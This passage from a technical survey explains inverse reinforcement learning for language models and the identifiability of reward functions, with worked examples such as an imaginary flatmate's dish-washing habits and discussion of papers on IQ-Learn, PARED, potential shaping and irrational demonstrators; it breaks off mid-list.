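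Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT also solves an IRL problem. They start from IQ-Learn, which trains a Q-function and calculates the reward from it. Without discounting, the reward for a token is its Q-value minus V of the text it leads to. Without a penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the total reward of the demonstration minus V of the prompt:

Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) − V(s₀) = Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

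The left-hand side subtracts V once for every stage of the text, from the prompt to the finished response. A finished response has a V of 0, so we can drop that term and pair each remaining V with the token written at that stage. The right-hand side is what SFT maximises. We can therefore read the raw scores that a fine-tuned model gives to tokens as Q-values and calculate a reward from them.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Every policy that gives each option some probability is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, as the analysis of AIRL showed, so a cloned policy always has a reward of this kind. In text, behaviour determines the total reward of a complete response, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens.

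Suppose people reply to an invitation with "Yes" half the time, "No thanks" 40% of the time and "No way" 10% of the time. If we use log-probabilities as rewards, "Yes" and "No" both get −0.69, "thanks" gets −0.22 and "way" gets −1.61. We could instead give "No" a reward of 0, "thanks" −0.92 and "way" −2.30. Every reply has the same total as before, so the predicted behaviour is the same, but all of a refusal's negative reward now falls on its second word. Li and colleagues describe SFT as learning a "dense" reward, meaning one for every token. The demonstrations don't determine that reward, which depends on the formula chosen to extract it.

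Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. This theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the equivalence with SFT holds only without any penalty, so the two results don't cover the same case.

### Why anyone would want the reward

SFT raises the probability of demonstrated responses, but it never corrects the model's own responses. With a reward, developers could train the model on its own outputs, even for prompts that nobody has answered. They could also sample several responses and return the one with the highest score (reranking).

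The fullest early test came from Google DeepMind. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that its loss for each token is

−log π(a | s) + λ × r(s, a)²

where r(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′) is the reward that the model implies. With λ = 0 this is plain SFT. Raising λ shrinks the implied rewards, which ties each token's probability to the values of the texts before and after it. The method needs only the recorded demonstrations.

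They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQ-Learn gave small improvements over SFT, produced more varied responses and was less prone to overfitting on the smallest datasets. An update of the largest T5 model took 1,355 milliseconds with IQ-Learn, compared with 1,031 for SFT. GAIL was much less practical. It worked with T5 only if training began from an SFT model, and it was very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2.

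Training on the model's own outputs, supposedly a main benefit of IRL, hardly improved task performance, though it did increase variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues say performance improved so little because a language model only adds to its text, so it can't fully recover after a mistake. Training on its own mistakes is therefore less useful unless the model can undo them.

### Going further in the direction of fine-tuning

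The log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model make a poor reward by themselves. A log-probability is never above 0, so each extra token tends to lower the total, and training favours short responses. Li and colleagues fix this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through SFT:

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate the reward by subtracting the response's log-probability before SFT from its log-probability after SFT, and give the whole reward at the end of the response.

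Both methods reward whatever became more likely during fine-tuning. Suppose a model opened 10% of its answers with a summary halfway through fine-tuning and 20% at the end. The reward for opening with a summary is log 2. If reinforcement learning also penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, with a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results. This gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a summary and 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.71 for no summary before rescaling, so the model now opens with a summary 36% of the time. A lighter penalty would raise this figure. This helps if fine-tuning stopped short of what the demonstrators wanted, but it exaggerates their habits along with their good judgement.

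Li and colleagues tested the idea on four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 examples from the Open-Orca dataset. GPT-4o compared each final model with its SFT version on three sets of prompts. The final models won 55% to 67% of these comparisons, and beat two other demonstration-only methods, SPIN and GSIL, in all twelve combinations of model and prompt set. But when the researchers left out the halfway model and used only log π_SFT, the reward that the equivalence with IRL supports, the resulting models did worse than the SFT versions in eleven of the twelve combinations.

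Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on a mixture of 326,000 demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning on the prompts, but not the responses, from another dataset, UltraFeedback. Mistral's average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4. Llama's accuracy at following instructions rose from 28% to 41%, compared with 31% after reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model trained on people's preferences. That is an impressive result for a reward that needed no preference data, though the comparison includes only one other reward model. However, Llama's accuracy on graduate-level science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning fell from 26% to 18%.

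### A reward with eight readable features

A reward made from log-probabilities is hard to inspect. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to eight features of a whole response. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five measure how much of the text belongs to each of five automatically derived topics, and the last is length. Their method, PARED, fits a logistic classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's own responses using these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration, and PARED refits the classifier as the model changes.

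GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations used in these experiments, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. Half were for adults and half for children, and the researchers fitted a separate reward for each audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model with the original. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour demonstrations over its own earlier responses, without a separate reward. "Evaluator's scores" means reinforcement learning on the average of Gemma's two scores, with no reward inferred from demonstrations.

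| Training | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Evaluator's scores | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then evaluator's scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Applying PARED after SFT improved both models, and on Qwen this combination had the best result. On Gemma, however, maximising the evaluator's scores directly worked much better than inferring from demonstrations how to combine those scores with other features. Two of PARED's eight features are another model's quality scores, so its success can't be credited to the demonstrations alone.

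With only 500 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) won 57.9% of comparisons on Qwen, while PARED won 64.6% without SFT and 65.5% after it. This fits the idea that learning a reward with few parameters can make better use of a small dataset than SFT can.

### Rewards from worked solutions

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to infer from worked solutions what makes reasoning good. A classifier that separates demonstrations from model outputs can succeed by recognising the demonstrator's style, so the method includes text in both styles among both the positive and negative examples. The positive examples are the demonstrations plus any model solution that reaches the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions plus copies of the demonstrations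 with errors inserted.

They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tried giving the reward once at the end, every 15 tokens or at every token. With the best choice in each case, the models solved 81% to 90% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, about 14 to 16 points more than after SFT. On scientific and medical questions, two of the models gained 1.7 to 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, and the third did worse than with SFT. The main comparison does not include scores for the models before training. Since the models were already instruction-tuned, SFT may have made them worse at mathematics, which would account for some of the gap.

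The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the learned reward uses information about whether the model's own attempts were right, which SFT does not use. Fanconi and colleagues call the method verifier-free because it compares the model's answer with the demonstration's answer rather than with an external answer key, but the two checks are equivalent if the demonstrations are correct.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether rewarding every token helps. One of Fanconi and colleagues' models solved 86% of the GSM8K problems when the reward came at the end, but only 38% when it came at every token. Zhang and colleagues found that token-level rewards caused problems with response length. But all four of Li and colleagues' models did better with token-level rewards than with a single reward at the end.

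Token-level rewards may still be useful for finding errors. When Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution, their best token-level reward dropped most sharply within one token of the change 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. But the classifier had trained on deliberately corrupted solutions, so these errors may be easier to find than the mistakes models make on their own. Reranking 16 solutions and choosing the highest-scoring one beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that had scored only 38%. Reranking never added more than 6.4 points with rewards given once at the end, which usually trained the best models.

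Many questions have no short answer that can be checked for a match. For these, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov's *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a second language model as a critic, which reasons about which of two answers is the expert's. The method is meant for data such as highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange. The critic doesn't need the answers to match, but without that check it may go back to recognising experts by their style.

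### Would more fine-tuning do as well?

A learned reward adds a second stage of training, so a fair test would give SFT the same data and the same computing time. None of these experiments fully does so. Zhang and colleagues came closest on computing time by extending SFT from two passes over the demonstrations to six. Mistral's average score fell from 30.0 to 24.2, mainly because it overfitted and got worse at mathematics. So repeating the same demonstrations is no substitute for their method. But reinforcement learning also had the UltraFeedback prompts, which the extended SFT did not use.

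A variant of the experiment added 9,000 demonstrations on UltraFeedback prompts to the SFT stage. Mistral's mathematics score dropped from 46% to 35%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 41%, so part of the benefit of reinforcement learning here was to repair damage from SFT.

Li and colleagues used the same prompts in both stages, so their data were equal, but they did not test longer SFT. Wiliński and colleagues ran SFT for a single pass over the 4,000 demonstrations, then PARED for 1,250 steps in which the model kept generating new responses. Their comparison with DPO is more informative because DPO also continues from SFT and uses the same demonstrations. After 250 steps, DPO reached 82.0% on Qwen, compared with 85.8% for PARED, with overlapping confidence intervals. A learned reward may be better than further training without one, but the difference is small on this evidence.

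### Quality or style

A reward that separates demonstrations from a model's outputs may detect that the demonstrations are better, or only that somebody else wrote them. Wiliński and colleagues tested this with a classifier that ranked a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random response from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the figure fell to 67.6%, where 50% is chance. Much of what the classifier had learned was therefore about which model wrote the text rather than the behaviour the demonstrations were meant to show.

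Length is the clearest example. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once and kept it fixed, it gave longer responses higher scores. After SFT, Qwen's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The reward ranked the model's responses above the demonstrations over 90% of the time, but the win rate was only 58.1%, compared with 79.0% from SFT alone. Refitting the classifier during training kept responses to about 648 tokens. The readable features were useful here because the researchers could see the large weights on length and connect them to the failure. Leaving length out of the features also solved the problem, and even the fixed reward then reached a win rate of 83.7%.

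Judges can have the same bias toward longer answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, has a version that corrects for length. In Zhang and colleagues' variant with the added demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised Llama's uncorrected win rate from 14% to 23%, while the corrected rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. Mistral showed the same pattern. The apparent improvement in conversation probably came from longer answers. The gains in mathematics and instruction following are more credible, because those benchmarks don't rely on a judge model's comparisons.

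Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the rank correlation between their learned rewards and each task's standard score was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. The scores for summaries and translations count words and phrases shared with a reference text, so a reward for resembling the demonstrations should track them well. Only the mathematics score measures whether the response is right. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the low correlation for mathematics more favourably, saying that only the final number counts towards the score, while most of the reward comes from the tokens before it.

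No person judged the responses in the main comparisons by Li and colleagues or by Wiliński and colleagues. Open-Orca's demonstrations came largely from earlier OpenAI models, and GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, may rate responses higher when they resemble those demonstrations. PARED's evaluator and judge are both Google models, though the judge compared each pair in both orders to remove any bias towards the first response. PARED's gain after SFT is also hard to attribute to closer imitation, because Qwen's responses ended up further from the demonstrations across the eight features than before. The judge's preference for the result doesn't show that the method recovered what the demonstrator was aiming for.

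### Beside preferences and checkable answers

In the standard sequence that Zeng and colleagues describe, SFT uses demonstrations, while the reward comes from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict these choices with the same formula that T-REX uses for rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on that reward. Fanconi and colleagues note that training for reasoning often relies on checking the final answer or on labels for individual steps. Inferring rewards from demonstrations is so far a research alternative for cases where comparisons are expensive and answers can't be checked.

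Rewards learned from demonstrations may also supplement a correctness check. Wiliński and colleagues describe a concurrent method, VARL, in which a checker decides whether a solution is correct and a learned reward then scores how it is written. The learned reward has less to measure, and a model can't earn a high score merely by making a wrong answer look like an expert's.

The experiments reported here trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. They are not evidence that any laboratory uses these methods in its released models, and the Google DeepMind paper does not claim that Google does.

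Inferring a reward from a demonstration also requires a stronger assumption than inferring one from a comparison. Someone who compares two responses has read both, but the Boltzmann model treats the writer of a single response as having chosen it from all possible responses. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation. If a doctor's written advice leaves out a treatment she had never heard of, the model counts the omission as evidence that she thought little of it.

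## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Suppose that the behavioural model, which was wrong about the doctor, is exactly right, and that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the probability of every action in every state. Infinitely many reward functions still fit the behaviour, and more observation would not rule out any of them. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. For most kinds of data, researchers now know fairly exactly how much of the reward function stays undetermined.

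### Zero, units and constants

A reward of zero everywhere fits any record of optimal behaviour, as it did in Ana's kitchen. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a better algorithm would not help, because an indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like one with real preferences. An algorithm that always classified indifferent agents correctly would therefore sometimes misclassify agents with preferences. Assuming Boltzmann rationality does rule out a zero reward in Ana's kitchen, because an indifferent Boltzmann agent would wash up on half of evenings and Ana washes up on 73%.

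Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour, just as counting in cents instead of dollars wouldn't. It does change the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β (doubling Ana's costs would raise her 73% probability to 88%), but an observer can infer the scale of the rewards from this only if β is known.

Adding the same number to every reward also doesn't change which behaviour is best, as long as the task never ends. If Ana received an extra 1 every evening, her discounted total would rise by 5 whatever she did. In a task that can end early, the same bonus would give the agent a reason to prolong it.

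Amin and Singh call these ambiguities "representational" and regard them as superficial. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and the rewards 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 describe the same preferences in different units. The ambiguity that matters is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

### Potential shaping

The best-known ambiguity of this kind comes from potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, that is zero once the task has ended, and change the reward to

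R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted extra terms along a trajectory that starts in s₀ and continues to s₁, s₂ and so on:

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every term after the first cancels, apart from a remainder that shrinks to zero. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀). The Q-values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

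The gaps between Q-values also stay the same, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour would not change either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that the soft Q-function shifts in the same way, so the result also holds for the maximum causal entropy model.

In an example with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in state S can go left to state L for a reward of 0 or right to state R for a reward of 1. From either state, the only move is to exit for a reward of 0, so going right is best. If L is then given a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, the reward for going left becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for exiting from L becomes −10. The discounted total for going left is still 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, and the total for going right is still 1. An observer could not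 distinguish the two reward functions from any demonstration in this environment.

Suppose the environment then changes so that going left ends the task at once. Going right still earns a true reward of 1, and going left earns 0. But an agent trained on the shaped reward now gets 9 for going left without the later deduction of 10, so it goes left.

This failure depends on how the learner stores the reward. If it stores one number for each state and action, going left in S is worth 9 whatever happens next. If it stores a number for each state, action and next state, the 9 applies to going left and arriving in L, and the shaping formula gives 0 for going left and finishing. Shaping in this form is harmless under any dynamics. But the demonstrator never went left and finished, so the learner can't infer the 0 from the data.

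### Every reward that fits

Shaping might have been one ambiguity among many. For demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model, and rewards that depend on state and action, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that it is the only one. With β set to 1, the rewards that produce a policy π are exactly

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

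where v can be any function of the state. Whatever v we choose turns out to be the soft value function under the resulting reward. The policy therefore contains no information at all about how good it is to be in one state rather than another.

Many reward functions fit Ana's 73%, depending on how we choose v. If v is −3.43 for a clean kitchen and −8.43 for a dirty one, the formula returns her true rewards. If v is 0 for both, it returns the log-probabilities that AIRL learned. If v is 0 for a clean kitchen and 10 for a dirty one, it describes someone who gains 10 from coming home to a dirty kitchen and 5 from washing up. Washing up also reduces this person's expected reward from mess by 4, so it is better than leaving the dishes by 1, just as it is for Ana. With the new flatmate, who washes up nine evenings out of ten, Ana would wash up on 35% of evenings and the person who likes mess on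 more than 98%.

The kitchen has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards to infer. The policy gives only one independent probability per state, which leaves two numbers undetermined. In general, one number per state is undetermined, and only one of these is the harmless constant.

Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment in a randomly generated world with 10 states and 5 actions. They computed the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and fitted a table of rewards to it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. Sampling error can't explain the mismatch, since the fitting procedure had the exact policy and dynamics.

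Economists have long known a version of this problem. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of how they behaved under the old policy can't reliably predict the effects of a new one.

### What each kind of data leaves open

A second ambiguity appears if the reward may also depend on the next state. When Ana leaves the dishes, the kitchen is equally likely to be clean or dirty in the next state. If we add 10 to her reward when it is clean and subtract 10 when it is dirty, her expected reward for leaving the dishes stays the same, and so does her behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, and they work out which changes to the reward each of the usual kinds of data cannot reveal.

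| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes of reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any change to transitions the agent can never reach |
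| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions and positive scaling; in some environments, other changes that keep the rewards in the same order |

The optimal policy in the first row is the weakest evidence about the reward. It shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, so the rewards of rejected actions can be arbitrarily low. An observer who sees only trajectories also doesn't know the best actions in states the demonstrator never visits.

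Comparisons of trajectory fragments narrow down the reward function the most because they can be very specific. A fragment can be as short as a single step, and one of the two can be empty, so the observer can learn whether one evening with a dirty kitchen is better or worse than nothing at all. Comparisons with an empty fragment determine even the reward function's additive constant.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones, just as a fallible demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one, because the error rate shows how much more someone values one option than another. Suppose Ben always ranks a 10-minute commute above a 20-minute one and a 20-minute one above a 30-minute one. His values for the three might be 0, −1 and −3, or 0, −2 and −3. Offered a road that takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, he should prefer a guaranteed 20 minutes under the first set of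 values and the gamble under the second. His ranking is the same under both sets, so we can't use it to tell which is his. If he sometimes reversed the ranking, we could tell from how often he reversed each comparison. But this works only if his errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise don't generally provide this information.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

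Skalse and colleagues treat the ambiguity between reward functions as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Someone who wants an optimal policy for Ana's current kitchen can use any reward function consistent with her 73%, including the one that rewards mess. Most kinds of data in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are the exception, for the reason Ben's gamble illustrates.

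The reassuring result no longer holds when the environment changes. In the example of S′-redistribution, the added 10 and the subtracted 10 cancelled because the two outcomes were equally likely. With the new flatmate, the kitchen is clean nine times out of ten, so the same change makes leaving the dishes better by 9 − 1 = 8. With the signs reversed, it makes leaving them worse by 8. More generally, we can choose any expected rewards for the combinations of state and action whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward function fits the old data perfectly and has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment.

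This theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible, but shaping can then cause the failure in the left/right example, so neither form of reward is safe by itself. However, the theorem shows only that terrible rewards fit the data. A learning algorithm may still happen to find a better one, as AIRL did with the damaged ant.

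### Watching the same preferences in two settings

Watching Ana with both flatmates lets us work out D, the penalty for a dirty kitchen, and c, the penalty for washing up. She washes up 73% of the time with the first flatmate, so 0.4 × D − c = 1, and 35% of the time with the second, so 0.08 × D − c = −0.6. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.32 × D = 1.6, so D is 5 and c is 1.

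We could also find D and c by observing a second person who has the same costs as Ana but is less patient. With a discount factor of 0.4, this person would wash up on exactly half of evenings, so 0.2 × D − c = 0. Together with Ana's first equation, this again gives D = 5 and c = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two settings meet a condition. Each policy has its own unknown function v, and the formula must give the same reward in both settings. This gives one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknowns for every state. The equations determine the reward up to a constant, unless two non-constant functions v can produce identical shaping terms in the two settings. When Cao and colleagues added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to their experiment, all six starting points led to the true reward, apart from a constant and a small numerical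 error.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a calculation. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and write the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side. Then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

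rank = 2|S| − 1

where the rank is the number of independent equations and |S| is the number of states. In Ana's kitchen the rank is 3, exactly what the condition requires.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The agent's actions must affect the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors are always enough in one family of problems with continuous states and actions, linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. They expect most of their other results to extend to continuous spaces with essentially the same proofs, given some technical care.

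A deadline can replace the second setting. Suppose Ana is moving out tomorrow. On her last evening the state of the kitchen no longer matters to her, so she compares only the immediate rewards and washes up with probability 27%, from which the observer can infer that c is 1. On the evening before, she still has to come home to the kitchen once, and the observer can then infer from her 73% probability of washing up that D is 5. Cao and colleagues also give exact conditions for this case. The reward must stay the same up to the deadline, and the observer must know what the final state is worth to the demonstrator. The second requirement is easy to get wrong. If Ana washes up on her last evening because she wants her flatmate to think well of her, an observer who assumes that the final state doesn't matter to her will conclude that she likes washing up.

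This assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly. Errors in them distort the estimate of D more when the two settings are similar. Suppose the observer overestimates Ana's 73% by two percentage points. With the two flatmates above, the estimate of D is off by about 0.3. If the second flatmate washed up on 55% of evenings instead of 90%, the same error would put the estimate off by about 2.5, half of D's true value.

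The rank test is also unreliable when the dynamics are estimated from data. Two identical environments will look slightly different in any finite sample, so the test may pass by accident. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a margin by which the test must pass, which depends on the size of the estimation error.

### Things that nobody's behaviour can reveal

The rank test extends to any number of demonstrators, but some preferences stay hidden however many people the observer watches. Suppose Ana hates rain. She can't affect the weather, so a penalty for rainy evenings lowers the total reward of every possible plan by the same amount. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes any variable that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm has to take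 the state of the market as given.

A reward function may not need to be identified to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from demonstrators in two environments is good enough to train an optimal policy in a third if observing a demonstrator there too would not narrow the set of candidate rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent one extra square at each step. The reward could not be identified, but after they had observed demonstrators under four patterns of wind, further demonstrators did not narrow the candidates. A policy trained on the learned reward was then optimal under a new pattern of wind, although the reward was wrong.

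This ambiguity matters more to somebody who wants to help. An assistant that could find Ana a job in a drier city would need to know how she feels about rain, which it can't infer from her behaviour in the old city.

Other people's choices cause a similar problem. Suppose Ana and her flatmate each decide once, at the same moment, whether to wash their own dishes. Watching Ana with flatmates who have different habits could show how much washing up is worth to her when the flatmate also does it and when the flatmate doesn't. But it couldn't show how much she enjoys having a flatmate who washes up, because that pleasure is the same whatever she does.

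Knowing the right features makes a reward much easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but two demonstrators gave only 552. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two demonstrators determined all three weights exactly. As with Abbeel and Ng's method, the result depends on choosing the right features.

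### Letting the observer design the setting

Amin and Singh ask how fast an observer could learn an agent's reward function if it could choose the environments in which the agent acts. They assume that the agent is perfectly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. They first give the observer complete control over the dynamics.

In the first stage, the observer sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of its pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. Half the states drop out after each round, so ten rounds find the best of 1,024 states, and ten more find the worst. In the second stage, the agent can stay in its present state for ever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it accepts at α = 0.5, its present state is worth no more than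 the midpoint between the best and the worst, and the next round tries a higher α. Each round halves the uncertainty about every state at once, so seven rounds determine all the rewards to within one hundredth of the full range. Each round uses one environment, so the whole procedure needs 27.

No one could or should do this to a person. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic, and they also consider an observer who can only choose from a given list of environments. They propose that the observer choose the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards at each step. This strategy is nearly as efficient as the best possible one.

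In one example, the observer can only add walls to a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x might care only about x, or it might also like square y, which lies on the way. Adding a wall that makes the route to x long and the route to y short can show which is true. In tests on a 10-by-10 maze, the most valuable square was worth 10, five others were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. The researchers tried many single mazes and several settings of a widest-margin rule, and even the best result had an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

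### Assumptions in place of data

When only one environment is available, narrowing the candidate rewards requires something besides behaviour, such as AIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues derive the exact condition under which this assumption determines the reward up to a constant, and the same condition applies to two discount factors. No function of the state, except a constant, may have the same expected next value under every action. The chessboard fails this condition, as it should, because a function that takes one value on black squares and another on white ones has the same next value whatever the player does. The three-state world in which actions have no effect also fails it, although it wrongly passes AIRL's own condition.

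Cao and colleagues also give a test of whether any state-only reward could have produced the observed policy. If Ana washed up on 73% of evenings after finding the kitchen clean but only 60% after finding it dirty, no state-only reward could explain her behaviour, because both percentages would have to come from the same difference in value between a clean and a dirty kitchen tomorrow. Her actual behaviour passes the test although her true reward is not state-only, so passing is weak evidence that a reward is state-only.

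Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in every state instead, as GenPQR does with its reference action. If we call this action the anchor, a₀, and its reward g(s), the formula for the reward becomes an equation for v:

v(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ × (expected v of the next state after a₀)

For a discount factor below 1, this has exactly one solution, which determines all the other rewards exactly, not just up to a constant. These rewards are correct only if g is right in every state. In Ana's kitchen, the usual assumption that doing nothing has zero reward was wrong. Errors in g are hard to notice because they amount to potential shaping, which doesn't affect predictions under the old dynamics.

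People's preferences can change, but letting the reward differ at every time step increases the ambiguity, because each step then has its own free function v. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this efficiently finds the smallest possible number of changes.

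The proof doesn't show that only one reward achieves that number, and at each step the algorithm takes one that fits. The preference for few changes is also an assumption about the person. It suits someone who switches from one goal to another, but someone who slowly grows tired of a job would appear to change goals suddenly a few times. Shehab and colleagues also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, but they have to approximate that search.

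### What a neural network selects

A deep network trained on one environment always returns a single reward function, even though many others fit the behaviour equally well. If the loss function contains no explicit rule for choosing among them, the result depends on the network's initial weights, its architecture and the training procedure.

We can work this through by hand for Ana's kitchen. Suppose we fit D and c by gradient ascent on the likelihood of her behaviour, starting from zero. Her behaviour depends only on 0.4 × D − c, so every update changes D and c in the same proportion, subtracting 1 from c for each 0.4 it adds to D. Training stops when 0.4 × D − c reaches 1, at D = 0.34 and c = −0.86. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly but wrongly implies that Ana enjoys washing up, as did the reward that IQ-Learn's penalty selected. If we start from D = 10 and c = 0 instead, training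 stops at D = 8.97 and c = 2.59, which also fits perfectly but is also wrong.

Even the units of the input affect which reward function training finds. Suppose the data file marks a dirty kitchen with a 10 instead of a 1. The information is the same, but updates to the weight on dirtiness now have a much larger effect, and training from zero stops at D = 2.35 and c = −0.06. With the new flatmate, a policy trained on this reward would wash up on 56% of evenings, compared with 71% for the first reward and 35% for Ana.

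A real network has many thousands of parameters, so it is much harder to calculate which of the equivalent rewards it will tend to learn. This tendency may be helpful, since a network tends to give similar rewards to similar situations, and people often do too. But a good fit to the demonstrations is no evidence that the network has learned the right reward, because every candidate fits equally well. Testing on more evenings from the same kitchen has the same problem. Training several networks and comparing their rewards is a better check, though it can miss errors that the networks share. For example, if five networks all behaved like the two-number model started near zero, they would all give the same wrong result, that Ana enjoys washing up.

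## Demonstrators whose rationality is unknown

Watching Ana with two flatmates showed how much she dislikes a dirty kitchen (D = 5) and washing up (c = 1), but only because the observer knew that she was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If β is unknown, her behaviour fits any values of β, D and c for which β × (0.4 × D − c) = 1 and β × (0.08 × D − c) = −0.6. Changing β to another positive number only rescales D and c, but β = −1 gives D = −5 and c = −1. Someone with these values would enjoy both dirty kitchens and washing up, tend to choose whatever she likes least, and behave exactly like Ana with any flatmate.

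The recordings contain no evidence against this description of Ana, though hardly anyone would take it seriously. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the same problem arises for every agent, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns R into a policy π, which is what the person does:

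p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. Perfect optimisation and the Boltzmann formula are two examples of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and the environment, so watching for longer would add nothing. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible if p(R) equals the observed policy.

Suppose Carl's canteen offers cake or salad, and he always takes cake. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

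- Carl prefers cake and chooses what he prefers.
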